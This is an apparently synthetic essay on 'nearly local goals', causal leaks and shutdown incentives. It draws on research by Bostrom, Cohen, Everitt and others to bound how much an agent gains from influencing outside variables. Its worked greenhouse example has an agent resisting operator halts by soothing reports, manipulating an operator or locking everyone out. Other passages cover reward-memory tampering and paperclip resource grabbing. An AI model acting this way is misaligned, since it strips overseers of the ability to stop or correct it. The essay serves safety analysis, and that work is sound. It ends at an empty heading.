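# Nearly Local Goals: Causal Leakage, Optimization Power and Safety Margins

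## Local goals, outside causes and the value of control

In decision theory and artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal. A goal is local if it depends only on the state of a bounded part of the world, called the domain, such as one room, machine or simulation. The domain's state alone then determines the agent's utility, the number that ranks outcomes from worse to better for the agent. For a chess program, winning the game on one particular board is a local goal, but making chess more popular is not. An outside variable is anything beyond the domain that could take different values, such as the weather or the decisions of the people who own the board.

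Safety researchers took an interest in local goals because agents with wider goals have reason to avoid being switched off. An agent usually achieves less once it is off, so almost any goal gives it some reason to stay on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) states this worry as a theorem, using assumptions that the philosopher Elliott Thornley set out in 2024. The theorem concerns an agent that can influence whether someone presses its off-button. Suppose its preferences are transitive, it does not care about tampering with the button as such, and a few further conditions hold. Then it will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and reliably cause the pressing if it has the opposite preference. The theorem does not cover an agent with no preference either way. A local goal seemed an easy way to get that indifference. If nothing outside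 the goal's domain can affect what happens inside it, the agent gains nothing by influencing outside events, so it has no reason to resist people outside the domain who would correct it.

Nick Bostrom proposed an early version of local goals, called domesticity, in *Superintelligence* (2014). Designers would motivate a system to act only on a small scale, in a narrow context and through a few kinds of action. The classic example, according to the commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), is an oracle, a machine in a closed box whose only final goal is to answer questions correctly.

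*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) develops the idea in much more detail. Its theoretical agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI cares only about the rewards of the current episode, which ends before the door opens. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then no change to the outside world could raise those rewards. The argument depends on the domain having a boundary in both time and space.

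If the operator opens the door early by pressing the button, BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step, which gives it a reason to care about what the operator decides. The design keeps that reason but puts the operator inside the domain, and Cohen and colleagues claim only that any power BoMAI seeks will stay within the box. They also raise a harder problem. The rewards are stored in computer memory, which people can alter, so an advanced agent might consider whether it could trick the operator into starting some process, after leaving the room, that changes the stored reward. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, "the reward is what the operator gave" and "the reward is what the computer stores" predict the same observations, so the agent cannot tell from experience alone which is right. Cohen and colleagues respond by giving BoMAI prior beliefs that favour models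 in which the outside world stands still during an episode. Their proof that BoMAI eventually loses interest in the outside world rests on a further assumption, for which they offer some experimental support.

Locality also comes in degrees. Adam Shimi's 2020 essay *Locality of Goals* measured it by the radius around a system that one must search to check whether the system has achieved its goal. Joe Collman objected in the comments that this distance depends on the state of the world. For example, if the goal is that a certain tray of seedlings be healthy, the check covers a few metres while the tray is in the greenhouse, but it may cover a whole county if someone drives off with the tray, even though the goal has not changed. We can avoid this problem by fixing the domain in advance and asking whether its state alone determines the utility. By that standard, "the seedlings in this greenhouse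 are healthy" is a local goal, but the goal about the tray is not, because the tray can leave the greenhouse.

Even with the domain fixed, a search radius shows only where to look for the result, and the causes of that result may lie much further away. The plants may be a short walk away, but a power cut fifty kilometres off can still kill them. A causal path from an outside variable into the domain's utility is a leak, and it is hard to think of a real domain without one. A stop button is a leak by design if stopping the agent changes what happens in the domain, which it usually does because the agent is presumably there to affect the domain. The argument for indifference therefore rarely applies as it stands, and we need to estimate how much an agent could gain through the leaks that remain.

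### Diagrams for incentives

A standard tool for that question is the influence diagram, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed in the 1980s to help people make decisions. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used it to predict what an artificial agent would want. In their version, every arrow represents a causal influence. A decision node represents the agent's choice, a utility node something the agent tries to maximize, and a chance node any other variable. Arrows into the decision node come from whatever the agent can observe before it chooses. A full model also specifies how the probabilities for each chance or utility node depend on the nodes that point to it. The agent then looks for a policy with the highest expected utility, where a policy is a rule for choosing what to do based on what it observes.

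Suppose an agent runs a greenhouse. The decision node is its growing plan, the utility node is the season's score, and one chance node records whether the human operators halt the agent partway through. Arrows run to the score from both the plan and the halt, and the arrow from the halt is the leak. An important question is whether the agent can influence the operators, because if it can, the diagram also needs an arrow from the plan to the halt.

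How much would the agent like to decide about halts for itself? Decision analysts have a measure for this, the value of control. Shachter and Heckerman, in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, credit it to Matheson's work of 1990 and describe it as the most a decision-maker should be willing to pay a hypothetical wizard to control an uncertain variable in the best possible way. To compute it, one takes the value of the decision problem with the wizard's help and subtracts its value without. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the same comparison. Write π for the agent's policy, g for the rule by which the outside variable X behaves, and E[U] for expected utility. Then

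value of control of X = (max of E[U] over both π and g) − (max of E[U] over π alone, with X following its usual rule).

The agent may change its policy to suit its new powers. It may also choose how X responds to X's causes, which can be worth more than forcing X to a single value. Shachter and Heckerman describe a firm that must stock its warehouse before it knows the demand. A wizard who makes the sales forecast accurate would help the firm a great deal, but one who fixes the forecast at "highest demand" would not help, because the forecast would then carry no information.

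The calculation assumes that the intervention acts on the chosen variable and affects the rest of the world only through it. A wizard granting a wish could break this assumption, as in the horror story in which a man wishes on a monkey's paw for wealth and receives it through the death of his son.

### Wanting control and having the means

A positive value of control means that an agent would control a variable if it could, but most agents lack that power. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, give the example of Mr Jones, who wants green grass and must decide whether to run the sprinkler. The weather also affects the grass, so Jones would like to control the weather, but he can't. His decision affects the grass only through the sprinkler.

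Everitt and colleagues use the term "instrumental control incentive" for cases where an agent would benefit from controlling a variable X and can influence it through its decision. An agent has this incentive if, for every optimal policy, expected utility would change if X took the value it would have had under some other decision while the original decision's other effects were kept. In a diagram, this is possible only where a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. Value of control requires only a path from X to the utility, with some qualifications about useless observations.

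Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks, which depend on the user's opinions. The opinions the user held beforehand have value of control, but the system cannot change them. It can influence the opinions the user holds after reading the posts, so it has an instrumental control incentive over those, and it may learn to stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict. They suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This gives the system a more local goal because the user's later opinions no longer affect its utility, though the system can still influence those opinions as much as before.

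A designer can also leave the path to the utility in place and remove the machine's means of using it. Everitt and colleagues show that a proposal by Stuart Armstrong removes the path in one case and the means in the other. A question-answering machine rewarded for correct forecasts has an incentive to make the world match its answers. It has some power to do so, since a respected forecast of bankruptcy can frighten investors and ruin the firm. Armstrong proposes flipping a coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer, but the machine's reward is 0 whatever happens, so it gains nothing by influencing them. On tails, nobody reads the answer, so it can't influence anyone, and another device later compares it with the truth and sets the reward accordingly.

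If the diagram is accurate, a wish to control a variable is harmless when the agent has no means of doing so. The same 2019 paper compares it to wishing that gravity were weaker. But diagrams are approximations, and a missing arrow would matter for a variable with high value of control and no known means of control. Everitt and colleagues mention that the right sequence of moves can make the game Super Mario run arbitrary code, an effect that most people would not have thought to include in a diagram. Cohen and colleagues draw a related conclusion from the memory-cell problem, that a reassuring diagram does not by itself guarantee that an agent in that situation will behave well.

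The lack of an incentive does not rule out harm either. An optimal policy can change an outside variable without gaining anything by it, and Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects from their definition of an incentive. An agent that cares only about its greenhouse has no reason to drain the village well, but it may do so anyway if it needs a lot of water. Locality was meant only to remove reasons for interfering with the world, including reasons for resisting correction.

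### Three optima and the stake

These incentive tests give a yes or no answer for a diagram. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help to compare the strength of incentives, and their later post leaves the degree of an agent's influence to future work. A yes is not much help for leaks that are real but faint, where one needs to know how strong the incentive is and how much influence the agent has.

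The sealed optimum is the best expected utility the agent can get while the outside variable keeps to its default behaviour. The actual optimum is the best it can get with the means it has, including any means of influencing the outside variable. The full-control optimum is the best it could get if it could also set the outside variable as it liked. The value of control is the full-control optimum minus the actual optimum, as in the formula above. The attainable gain is the actual optimum minus the sealed optimum, or what the agent can already gain through the outside variable. The stake is the full-control optimum minus the sealed optimum, which equals the attainable gain plus the value of control. Only "value of control" is an established term, and the other names are used here for convenience.

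The scheme assumes that the agent can do its work without disturbing the outside variable. The agent can therefore always leave the variable alone, so the actual optimum is at least as high as the sealed one. An agent with full control could also let the variable run as before, so the full-control optimum is at least as high as the actual one.

Now put numbers on the greenhouse. The state of the crop at the end of the season gives a score from 0 to 100, and the agent cares about nothing else. An undisturbed season scores 95. In 1% of seasons the operators halt the agent, for reasons that have nothing to do with the crop, and a halted season scores 15. The sealed optimum is therefore

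0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 15 = 94.2.

With full control, the agent would prevent every halt and score 95 every time. The stake is 0.8 points.

Suppose next that the agent can halve the chance of a halt without reducing the crop, perhaps by sending the operators soothing reports. Its actual optimum is 0.995 × 95 + 0.005 × 15 = 94.6. The attainable gain and the value of control are both 0.4. The agent also has an instrumental control incentive on halts, because if it kept its optimal plan in every other respect but halts occurred as often as they would have without the soothing reports, its expected score would drop from 94.6 to 94.2.

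Agents with more influence over the operators divide the same 0.8 points differently.

| Lowest chance of a halt the agent can achieve | Actual optimum | Attainable gain | Value of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no influence) | 94.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5% | 94.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 94.92 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 0% (full influence) | 95 | 0.8 | 0 |

As the agent grows more capable, value moves from the last column to the one before it, while the stake stays the same. The value of control is therefore a poor safety measure on its own. It falls to zero as the agent gains the power to block every halt, and an auditor who watched only that number might mistake the fall for good news. The stake avoids this problem because it does not depend on the agent's present influence over the operators, though it can change for other reasons. If the agent became a better gardener and an undisturbed season scored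 99, while halted seasons still scored 15, the stake would rise to 0.84.

The example assumes that useful work in the greenhouse does not make a halt more likely. If any such work irritated the operators and doubled the chance of a halt, the actual optimum would be 93.4, below the sealed optimum, and the "attainable gain" would be −0.8. The example also assumes that halts are unrelated to the state of the crop. If the operators stepped in mainly when they saw blight on the leaves, an agent that blocked them would save a diseased crop from interruption and could hardly count on scoring 95 points. Shachter and Heckerman make a similar distinction with income tax. Being able to choose to pay no tax is very different from learning that you will pay none, since in the latter case you have probably lost your job. Likewise, scores from seasons that happened to have no halt may not be a good guide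 to what an agent would gain by preventing halts.

### Faint leaks and hard selection

A leak can be faint because its path is weak or because its path is rare. A weak path is always open but changes the utility only slightly. Suppose that dust from a nearby road settles on the greenhouse glass every season, and that without it the undisturbed score would be 95.1 instead of 95. The stake in the road is then about 0.1 points. A rare path seldom operates by default but changes the utility a lot when it does. The operators' halt is a rare path. It lowers the score by 80 points in one season out of a hundred, so the stake is 0.8 points.

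So the rare path matters eight times as much to the agent as the weak one. Someone studying the greenhouse could easily get the opposite impression, because the dust is there every day, while the chance of seeing no halt in twenty seasons is about 82% (0.99^20). The 1% is also only the default rate, and the rate an agent could achieve by trying to cause a halt may be different. That difference matters for any attempt to cap the stake.

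Whether an agent finds a way to use a faint leak presumably depends on how hard it searches, which optimization power is meant to measure. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed finding the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieves, by the agent's own ranking. Optimization power in bits is the base-two logarithm of that share's reciprocal, so a smaller share means more power. The review *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes, which is in the top quarter and therefore counts as two bits. Yudkowsky notes that plans can be measured in the same way, by how unlikely a plan drawn without any selection is to have such a high expected utility.

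Measuring optimization over plans requires a base distribution, which is the spread of plans an agent would produce before selecting for high utility. The best of n random draws typically lies in about the top 1/n of that spread, so picking it counts as log2(n) bits of optimization. An agent that draws eight plans at random and keeps the best has applied 3 bits. With 1,024 plans it applies 10 bits, and with about a million it applies 20. Each additional bit doubles the number of plans the agent must consider.

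One known weakness of the measure is that its results depend heavily on the base distribution, and there is no agreed way to choose one. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observed that getting a taco counts for few bits in Berkeley, where it is easy, and many in a desert, where it is hard. The commenter held that finding the right default distribution is basically the entire problem. In the greenhouse example, if the base distribution contains only watering schedules, no amount of selection will produce a soothing report to the operators. If one plan in a thousand includes such a report, about 10 bits of selection will usually give the agent at least one such plan to consider.

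Bits also depend only on the order of the options, not the distances between them. The review considers a repair that would measure the share of default expected utility, above the worst possible outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. It fails because anyone can push the result towards zero by adding a terrible outcome to the list, even one with no chance of occurring. The missing distances matter for faint leaks because an agent that always takes the better of two otherwise identical plans will choose the one that gains 0.4 points by making halts rarer, and would do so just as surely if the gain were 0.0004.

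## The case that a weak path gives only a weak incentive

In practice, a plan that reaches outside the domain usually takes extra time or materials, and it may fail. Someone who relies on a leak being weak can therefore accept that the agent is not indifferent to the outside world, and still argue that it will leave that world alone because it would lose more than it could gain by trying to influence it. The argument works only if there is an upper limit on the gain that holds however capable the agent is.

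### A cap on the stake

The limit depends on how much an outside variable can change what happens in the domain. A common measure of this is total variation distance, which Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, define as the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. If a crop scores above 90 in 70% of seasons when a nearby road is open and in 72% when it is closed, the distance between the two distributions of scores is at least 0.02. The distance ranges from 0, when the distributions are the same, to 1, when they do not overlap.

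Suppose that, whatever plan the agent follows, no setting of the outside variable can move the distribution of the domain's score by more than ε from its default. The expected score rises most if a probability of ε moves from the worst possible score to the best, which adds ε times the range of the score. So for any single plan, controlling the outside variable raises the expected score by at most that much.

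Now take the best combination of plan and outside setting that an agent with full control could find. Keep the plan, but put the outside variable back to its default behaviour. The expected score falls by at most ε times the range. What remains is the score of a plan that the agent could have followed with the outside variable at its default, so it cannot exceed the sealed optimum. Therefore

stake = full-control optimum − sealed optimum ≤ ε × (best possible score − worst possible score).

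The attainable gain is part of the stake, so it has the same cap. The agent's intelligence does not appear in the formula. A more intelligent agent finds better plans, but it can get most of their value without affecting the outside variable. This requires only that ε hold for those plans too, including any that would increase the leak.

In the greenhouse, preventing every halt moves 1% of the probability from a score of 15 to a score of 95, so the stake is 0.8 points. Scores run from 0 to 100, which caps the stake at 1 point however good a gardener the agent becomes. It would reach that cap only if undisturbed seasons scored 100 and halted ones scored 0.

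That calculation considered only the outside setting that the agent would like best. The operators could also halt every season, which would shift the distribution by 0.99 and make the cap a useless 99 points. Leaving out such settings is legitimate because the derivation needs ε only for the setting that an agent with full control would choose, and no agent in this example would choose more halts. But an event's default rarity limits only what an agent can gain by preventing it, not what it can gain by bringing it about. Suppose a neighbour lends the greenhouse some lamps in one season in a hundred, which lifts the score from 95 to 99. By default the lamps add 0.04 points on average, but an agent that could have them every season would gain another 3.96.

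Total variation distance also ignores how far the scores move. If road dust lowers the score from exactly 95.1 to exactly 95, the two distributions do not overlap, so the distance is 1 and the cap is 100 points, although the stake is only 0.1 points. For a weak path like this one, bounding the expected score directly works better. If no outside setting can raise the expected score by more than d points under any plan, then by the same derivation the stake is at most d.

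Caps for separate leaks add up. Fifty leaks that can each shift the distribution by up to 0.01, regardless of the others, may together shift it by up to 0.5. A cap for one faint leak therefore doesn't cover a domain with many, and establishing ε for a real machine is a separate problem.

### The cost rule

The small size of the stake affects behaviour when acting outside the domain requires the agent to give up some expected score. The agent acts outside only if the attainable gain, calculated before subtracting this loss, is larger than the loss. The cap limits the gain to ε times the range, so no agent can benefit from an outside act that loses more than that.

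Suppose the greenhouse agent could prevent every halt by writing long daily reports to the operators, but spending that time away from the plants would lower its score by 2 points. It would then score 93 every season, which is below its sealed optimum of 94.2, so it does better to leave the operators alone and accept the occasional halt. Risk can have the same effect as lost time. If the reports take no time but there is a 2.5% chance that the operators realize what the reports are for and halt the season, the expected score is also 93 (0.975 × 95 + 0.025 × 15).

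These costs count only because they reduce the crop's score. An agent with a purely local goal gives no weight to annoying the operators, breaking a contract or spending somebody else's money unless the consequences affect the greenhouse, so it may ignore costs that a human manager would consider heavy. Designers can add a separate penalty. Costs can also fall as an agent becomes more capable, or matter more once it has used up the improvements available inside the domain.

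The rule must also compare gains and losses over the same period. If a single effort lowered the score by 2 points but prevented halts for good, an agent that cared about only one season would still not make that effort. An agent that cared about the total score over ten seasons would, because it would gain 8 points for the 2 it lost.

### Errors about the outside world

Planning research gives some independent support for neglecting weak influences. In influence-based abstraction, a planner in a large world models a few local variables in detail and replaces everything else with a forecast of how the rest of the world will act on them. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek, 2020) gives the example of a planetary rover that gets a reward for reaching a target and a penalty for each failed step. A satellite sometimes sends the rover a route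 plan, which makes its steps more likely to succeed. Whether the satellite sends a plan depends on its battery and perhaps on its other duties, but the rover needs only the probability that a plan will arrive next, given the record of when plans arrived before. If those probabilities are right, the rover can plan as well as it would with a model of the whole satellite.

Congeduti and colleagues work out how much the rover can lose if the probabilities are slightly wrong. They start from a known result about planners that misjudge the chances of moving from one state to the next, whose losses are at most proportional to their largest error. They then show that the error in these local chances is never greater than the error in the forecast of outside influence, because the local chances are an average weighted by that forecast. Together the two steps give

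value lost ≤ 2 × h² × |R| × (largest forecast error).

Here h is the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent collects rewards, and |R| is the size of the largest reward in one step. The forecast error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and the predicted probabilities, which is twice their total variation distance. It must be taken at the history and time where it is largest.

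The limit on the agent's loss grows with the square of the horizon h, because a mistake can happen at any of h steps and can spoil up to h steps' worth of rewards. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the forecast error is 0.001, the agent can lose at most 0.2 out of a possible 10 over 10 steps, and at most 20 out of 100 over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps the limit is 2,000, which is more than the 1,000 the agent could earn, so it doesn't constrain the loss.

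Although an upper bound can be far too pessimistic, real stakes can grow in nearly the same way as this one. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for every step that its greenhouse stays open, and at each step there is a 0.05% chance that the operators close it for good. Removing that chance changes the probabilities by 0.001 on the same measure of error. The last column of the table shows how much removing it would be worth to the agent.

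| Horizon in steps | Most the agent could earn | Bound on loss from a forecast error of 0.001 | Stake in preventing permanent closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 (no limit) | 213 |

Each time the horizon becomes ten times longer, the stake grows almost ninetyfold, because a closure is permanent. If every closure lasted a single step, the three stakes would be 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5. A leak of a given strength is therefore much less worrying in an agent like BoMAI, which cares only about the rewards of one short episode, than in an agent with a long horizon.

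The theorem assumes that everyone else follows a fixed policy. Congeduti and colleagues point out that a fixed policy can be a rule for learning from experience, so the assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. The theorem can also cover operators who react to what the agent does, as long as their way of reacting stays the same.

They also tested the idea on three small simulated problems: the rover, a traffic light in a network of four junctions, and a pair of firefighters protecting three houses. A neural network learned to forecast the outside influence, and they then computed the best policy for the resulting local model. Better forecasts went with better policies in all three problems, and in the rover problem the policies were close to optimal after about six rounds of training. But the horizons were only four to six steps, so the experiments do not test the long horizons where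 the bound stops being useful.

### Influence that fades with distance

Other results concern leaks whose source is far away. Qu and colleagues study networks of agents, such as wireless devices that interfere with each other or road links with traffic signals. In the basic model, an agent's next state depends on its own action, its current state and the current states of its immediate neighbours. Each agent follows a localized policy, meaning that it chooses its action based only on its own state. Later rewards count for less, with a reward that arrives t steps from now multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

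Pick one agent, and hold fixed the current states and actions of every agent within κ hops of it. Then change the current states and actions of all the others in any way. Qu and colleagues prove that the first agent's expected discounted reward changes by at most

(r̄ / (1 − γ)) × γ^(κ+1),

where r̄ is the largest reward in one step. They call this the exponential decay property. It holds because an effect can travel only one hop per step. A change that starts κ + 1 hops away cannot affect the agent's rewards until κ + 1 steps later, and by then the discount has shrunk all the rewards it could affect.

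With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of up to 1, the most an agent can earn is 10. Everything beyond 10 hops can then change its expected reward by up to about 3.1, and everything beyond 50 hops by up to about 0.05. These limits hold however strong the links are, because they come entirely from discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the most the agent can earn is 100, and the limits at the same two distances are about 90 and 60. Qu and colleagues find faster decay in networks where the distribution of each agent's state and action approaches its long-run form by a factor μ per step. The discount factor γ in the decay rate then becomes γμ.

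Researchers still use this result to make learning in large networks practical. In *Causality Meets Locality*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2025) have each agent estimate its future rewards from a small neighbourhood and ignore the nearby variables that have no causal route to those rewards. Ignoring them at most doubles the error bound. In their tests, agents trained this way adapted to new conditions faster than agents that learned from scratch.

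An agent that values the distant future as much as the present has no discount to shrink late effects, so the links have to be weak. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier theorem for this case. For each agent, the theorem adds up the largest shifts, in total variation distance, that each neighbour's state and the agent's own state and action can cause in the agent's next state. If the total is at most some number ρ below 1 for every agent, distant influences shrink by a factor of ρ per hop. For example, if four neighbours can each shift an agent by 0.2 and its own state and action can shift it by 0.1, the total is 0.9 and the agent satisfies the condition. If each neighbour could shift it by 0.25, the total would be 1.1 and the theorem would give no guarantee.

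So weak links can protect even a patient agent if they are weak enough in total. This is close to what a designer would want from a safety margin. As with the simple cap, many weak leaks can equal one strong one.

### Weak links in the short and long run

Economists faced a similar question in the early 1960s, since they often studied one country's economy while paying little attention to the rest of the world. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) analysed what they called nearly decomposable systems, whose variables fall into groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. The behaviour of such a system is approximately the sum of two parts. One is a set of independent groups, which describes the short run, when one can ignore the weak links. The other is a simpler system with a single variable for each group, which describes the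 long run, when each group moves more or less as a unit and the links between groups determine where the units go.

The usual illustration is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Within hours the cubicles in any one room are at nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ from each other. Days later the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Suppose two rooms start 20 degrees apart and the gap shrinks by 0.1% a minute. After an hour the gap is still 18.8 degrees, and someone studying one room could ignore the other. After a day it is 4.7 degrees, and after a week it is less than a thousandth of a degree. The wall still insulates as well as it did at the start, but each room's final temperature now depends heavily on how warm the other room was. A thermostat agent whose goal was the temperature of its room in an hour would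 have little stake in the room next door, but if its goal was the temperature in a week and it had no heater of its own, its stake would be large.

*Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems* (Fisher and Ando, 1962) presents this theorem to political scientists, along with a second theorem that Ando and Fisher had developed from it. The second theorem covers systems in which one group strongly influences another but is only weakly influenced in return, as might be the case with a national government and a small town. In both theorems, how weak a link must be depends on how accurate the approximation needs to be. Any standard short of perfect accuracy can be met with links that are weak but not zero.

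A designer who can tolerate a small error could take some comfort from that. But Fisher and Ando warn that the theorems were known to hold only for linear relations, in which effects stay in proportion to their causes. In *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, Fisher (1963) obtained similar results for the long-run behaviour of one class of nonlinear systems. An off-switch is highly nonlinear, since slightly more pressure on the button may shut the whole system down. In *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, Courtois (1975) studied the accuracy of the approximation for systems that involve chance. He found that the error depends not only on the strongest coupling between groups but also on properties of the groups themselves, such as how tightly each one holds together.

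### Why a small loss does not mean that an agent will ignore the leak

The main objection to using these results as safety arguments is that they limit how much an agent would lose by ignoring the outside world, but do not show that it will ignore it. A shopkeeper who loses a penny a day to a faulty till may reasonably do nothing, but would fix the till if that took no effort. An optimizer that finds an effortless way to avoid a tiny loss will likewise use it.

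The economists' theorems are the furthest from the case that matters, because they describe how weak links behave when everyone leaves them alone. In the building example, heat passes through the wall at a fixed rate, but an agent that wanted a warmer room might open a door.

The experiments by Congeduti and colleagues have a related gap. Their neural network learned to forecast outside influence from records of an agent that acted at random. The theorem requires the forecast to be good for every possible history, but the experiments measured only the average error. An agent trying to influence the satellite could cause histories that random behaviour almost never produces, and the forecast might be poor for those histories.

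Randomness plays a similar part in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Networked Systems* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which allows distant agents to affect each other directly at random moments. If the chance of such a link falls exponentially with distance, influence still fades almost exponentially. If it falls more slowly, as in models of "small world" social networks, influence fades more slowly too. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of up to 1, the paper's formula implies that a direct link to an agent's reward that opens in only 1% of steps lets a source at any distance have an effect of up to about 0.9. This is roughly twenty times the limit of 0.05 for sources more than 50 hops away in a network without such links. The paper draws these links by chance and leaves links chosen by an adversary to future research, whereas an agent with a telephone can choose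 when to call.

Some evidence also suggests that harder optimization weakens the guarantees themselves. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) studies networks without discounting and separates two ways in which one agent's state can affect another's, either directly through the environment or by changing what some agent does. In one example, the second agent's next state copies the first agent's last action. This link is very strong, but if the first agent behaves in almost the same way whatever its own state is, that state has almost no effect on the second agent.

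How much an agent's behaviour changes with the state therefore matters as well as the wiring. Chakraborty and colleagues consider agents that choose better-looking actions more often, with a temperature that sets how strong the preference is. At a high temperature the choices are nearly random, and at a low one the agent nearly always takes the action that looks best. Their upper limit on how sharply the agent reacts is inversely proportional to the temperature until the limit reaches its maximum, so halving the temperature can double the limit. They describe a trade-off between guaranteeing that influence stays local, which favours high temperatures, and getting close to the best possible reward, which favours low ones. A guarantee established for an agent that chooses fairly randomly may therefore not hold for one that picks the best-looking action more reliably, though losing the guarantee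 does not prove that distant influences have become strong.

A defender of weak paths can accept all this and still rely on the cap. The derivation of the cap already compares the best plans and the best outside settings, so a more thorough search cannot find anything it missed, as long as ε holds for all of them. The cost rule then connects the cap to behaviour, which the other results do not do. If every way of preventing halts requires the greenhouse agent to give up more than 0.8 points, even a perfect optimizer will leave the operators alone, because it will correctly calculate that interfering would be a net loss.

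## The case that a strong optimizer will use any open path

The greenhouse agent leaves the operators alone only while interfering costs it more than it gains. If that balance tips, the same agent with the same goal will start to interfere. The argument that it will tip, for a strong enough optimizer, has four steps:

1. An exact maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected utility, so it prefers any net gain to none, however small.
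2. As it uses up the improvements available inside its domain, the leak becomes the main thing left to improve.
3. As it grows more capable, acting outside the domain costs it less.
4. A small gain does not imply a small action. The best way to secure 0.8 points may be a drastic one.

Step 1 is true by definition. The rest depends on the domain and on what the agent can do outside it.

### Falling costs

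In the earlier example, the agent could prevent every halt by writing long reports to the operators, but the lost time lowered the crop's score by 2 points. The table shows what happens if that loss shrinks and everything else stays the same. If the agent leaves the operators alone, the expected score is 94.2 in every case.

| Cost of preventing every halt | Expected score if the agent prevents them | Net gain |
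|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93 | −1.2 |
| 1 | 94 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 94.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 94.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 0.7 |

The agent's behaviour changes abruptly. It writes no reports when doing so loses it 0.81 points, but writes them every day when the loss is 0.79. Someone who watched it for years at a loss of 1 point would see no apparent interest in the operators, and could easily mistake this for a lasting trait.

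A stronger agent loses less by writing the reports, partly because it has less left to do in the greenhouse. Suppose the reports take an hour a week, and an undisturbed season scores 97 − 40/t, where t is the number of hours a week that the agent spends on the plants. An agent with 5 hours a week scores 89, and giving up one of those hours lowers its score by 2 points, to 87. An agent with 20 hours scores 95, and giving up an hour lowers its score by only about 0.1 points. The operators, the reports and the halts are the same in both cases, but the second agent has more time than it can put to good use on the plants. A faster agent would probably also write the reports in less than an hour.

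This argument depends on diminishing returns. If a machine's goal is to prove as many theorems as it can before a deadline, there may always be another theorem to prove, so an hour spent outside the domain may always mean fewer theorems. Some obstacles to acting outside the domain can also grow with capability, since operators are likely to watch a powerful agent more closely. Designers can also reduce what the agent gains by preventing halts. If halts happened in only one season in a thousand, preventing them would gain the agent 0.08 points, less than the 0.1 points it would lose by doing so. But the operators would then be stopping the agent only a tenth as often, which would weaken their control over it.

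### Small gains and drastic actions

Suppose the agent has three ways to deal with halts. Sending soothing reports halves the chance of a halt and deducts no points, for an expected score of 94.6. Talking an operator into ignoring most alarms lowers the chance to 0.1% but deducts 0.1 points, for an expected score of 94.82. Locking everyone out of the site prevents halts completely but deducts 0.05 points, for a score of 94.95. A maximizer locks everyone out because that plan scores 0.13 points more than the next best one.

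An agent might go to such lengths even for a small gain. People usually wouldn't, because they have other things to lose. But the numbers on a utility scale matter only in comparison with each other. If we multiplied every score by a thousand, the stake would be 800 points instead of 0.8, and the agent would make exactly the same choices.

A better reason to expect restraint is that drastic actions can go wrong. If the lockout had a 1% chance of failing and leading the operators to halt the season, its expected score would be 94.15, slightly worse than doing nothing. A plan to prevent a rare event is worth attempting only if it fails even more rarely than the event happens. The fainter the leak, the more reliable the agent has to be, so a faint leak gives some protection against an agent of limited skill, but very little against one that can carry out a lockout almost without risk.

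The best-known example of a modest goal with far-reaching consequences comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Someone tells a very capable machine to make exactly one million paperclips, hoping that a fixed target will keep it from making paperclips endlessly. The machine makes them but cannot be sure that it has, because it may have miscounted or its memories may be false. As long as there is some chance of error, it does better by its own standard to keep checking than to stop, and more equipment would let it check more thoroughly. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on such failures, describes the same problem for a goal of only ten paperclips. This result is called infrastructure profusion, in which a machine turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense.

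Suppose the first count leaves a one in a thousand chance of an error, and each recount divides that chance by ten. The first recount raises the probability of success by 0.0009, the next by 0.00009, and so on. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, and the machine keeps checking because its goal gives it no other use for its steel, electricity and computers. Making a batch of paperclips in a warehouse is about as local as a goal can be, yet the machine's demand for outside resources does not shrink in proportion to what it can still gain from them.

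The example holds only under certain conditions. Recounting is useful only if the machine can still correct any error it finds. If the goal were to have a million paperclips at midnight, checking after midnight would be pointless, though the machine might still seize a great deal of equipment before then. If it had to make a million every year, seizing equipment might provoke people to shut down the next year's production, and that risk would soon outweigh the chance that many careful counts had all been wrong. A time limit and having something to lose therefore both help, but neither removes the preference for tiny gains.

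### Routes that designers do not foresee

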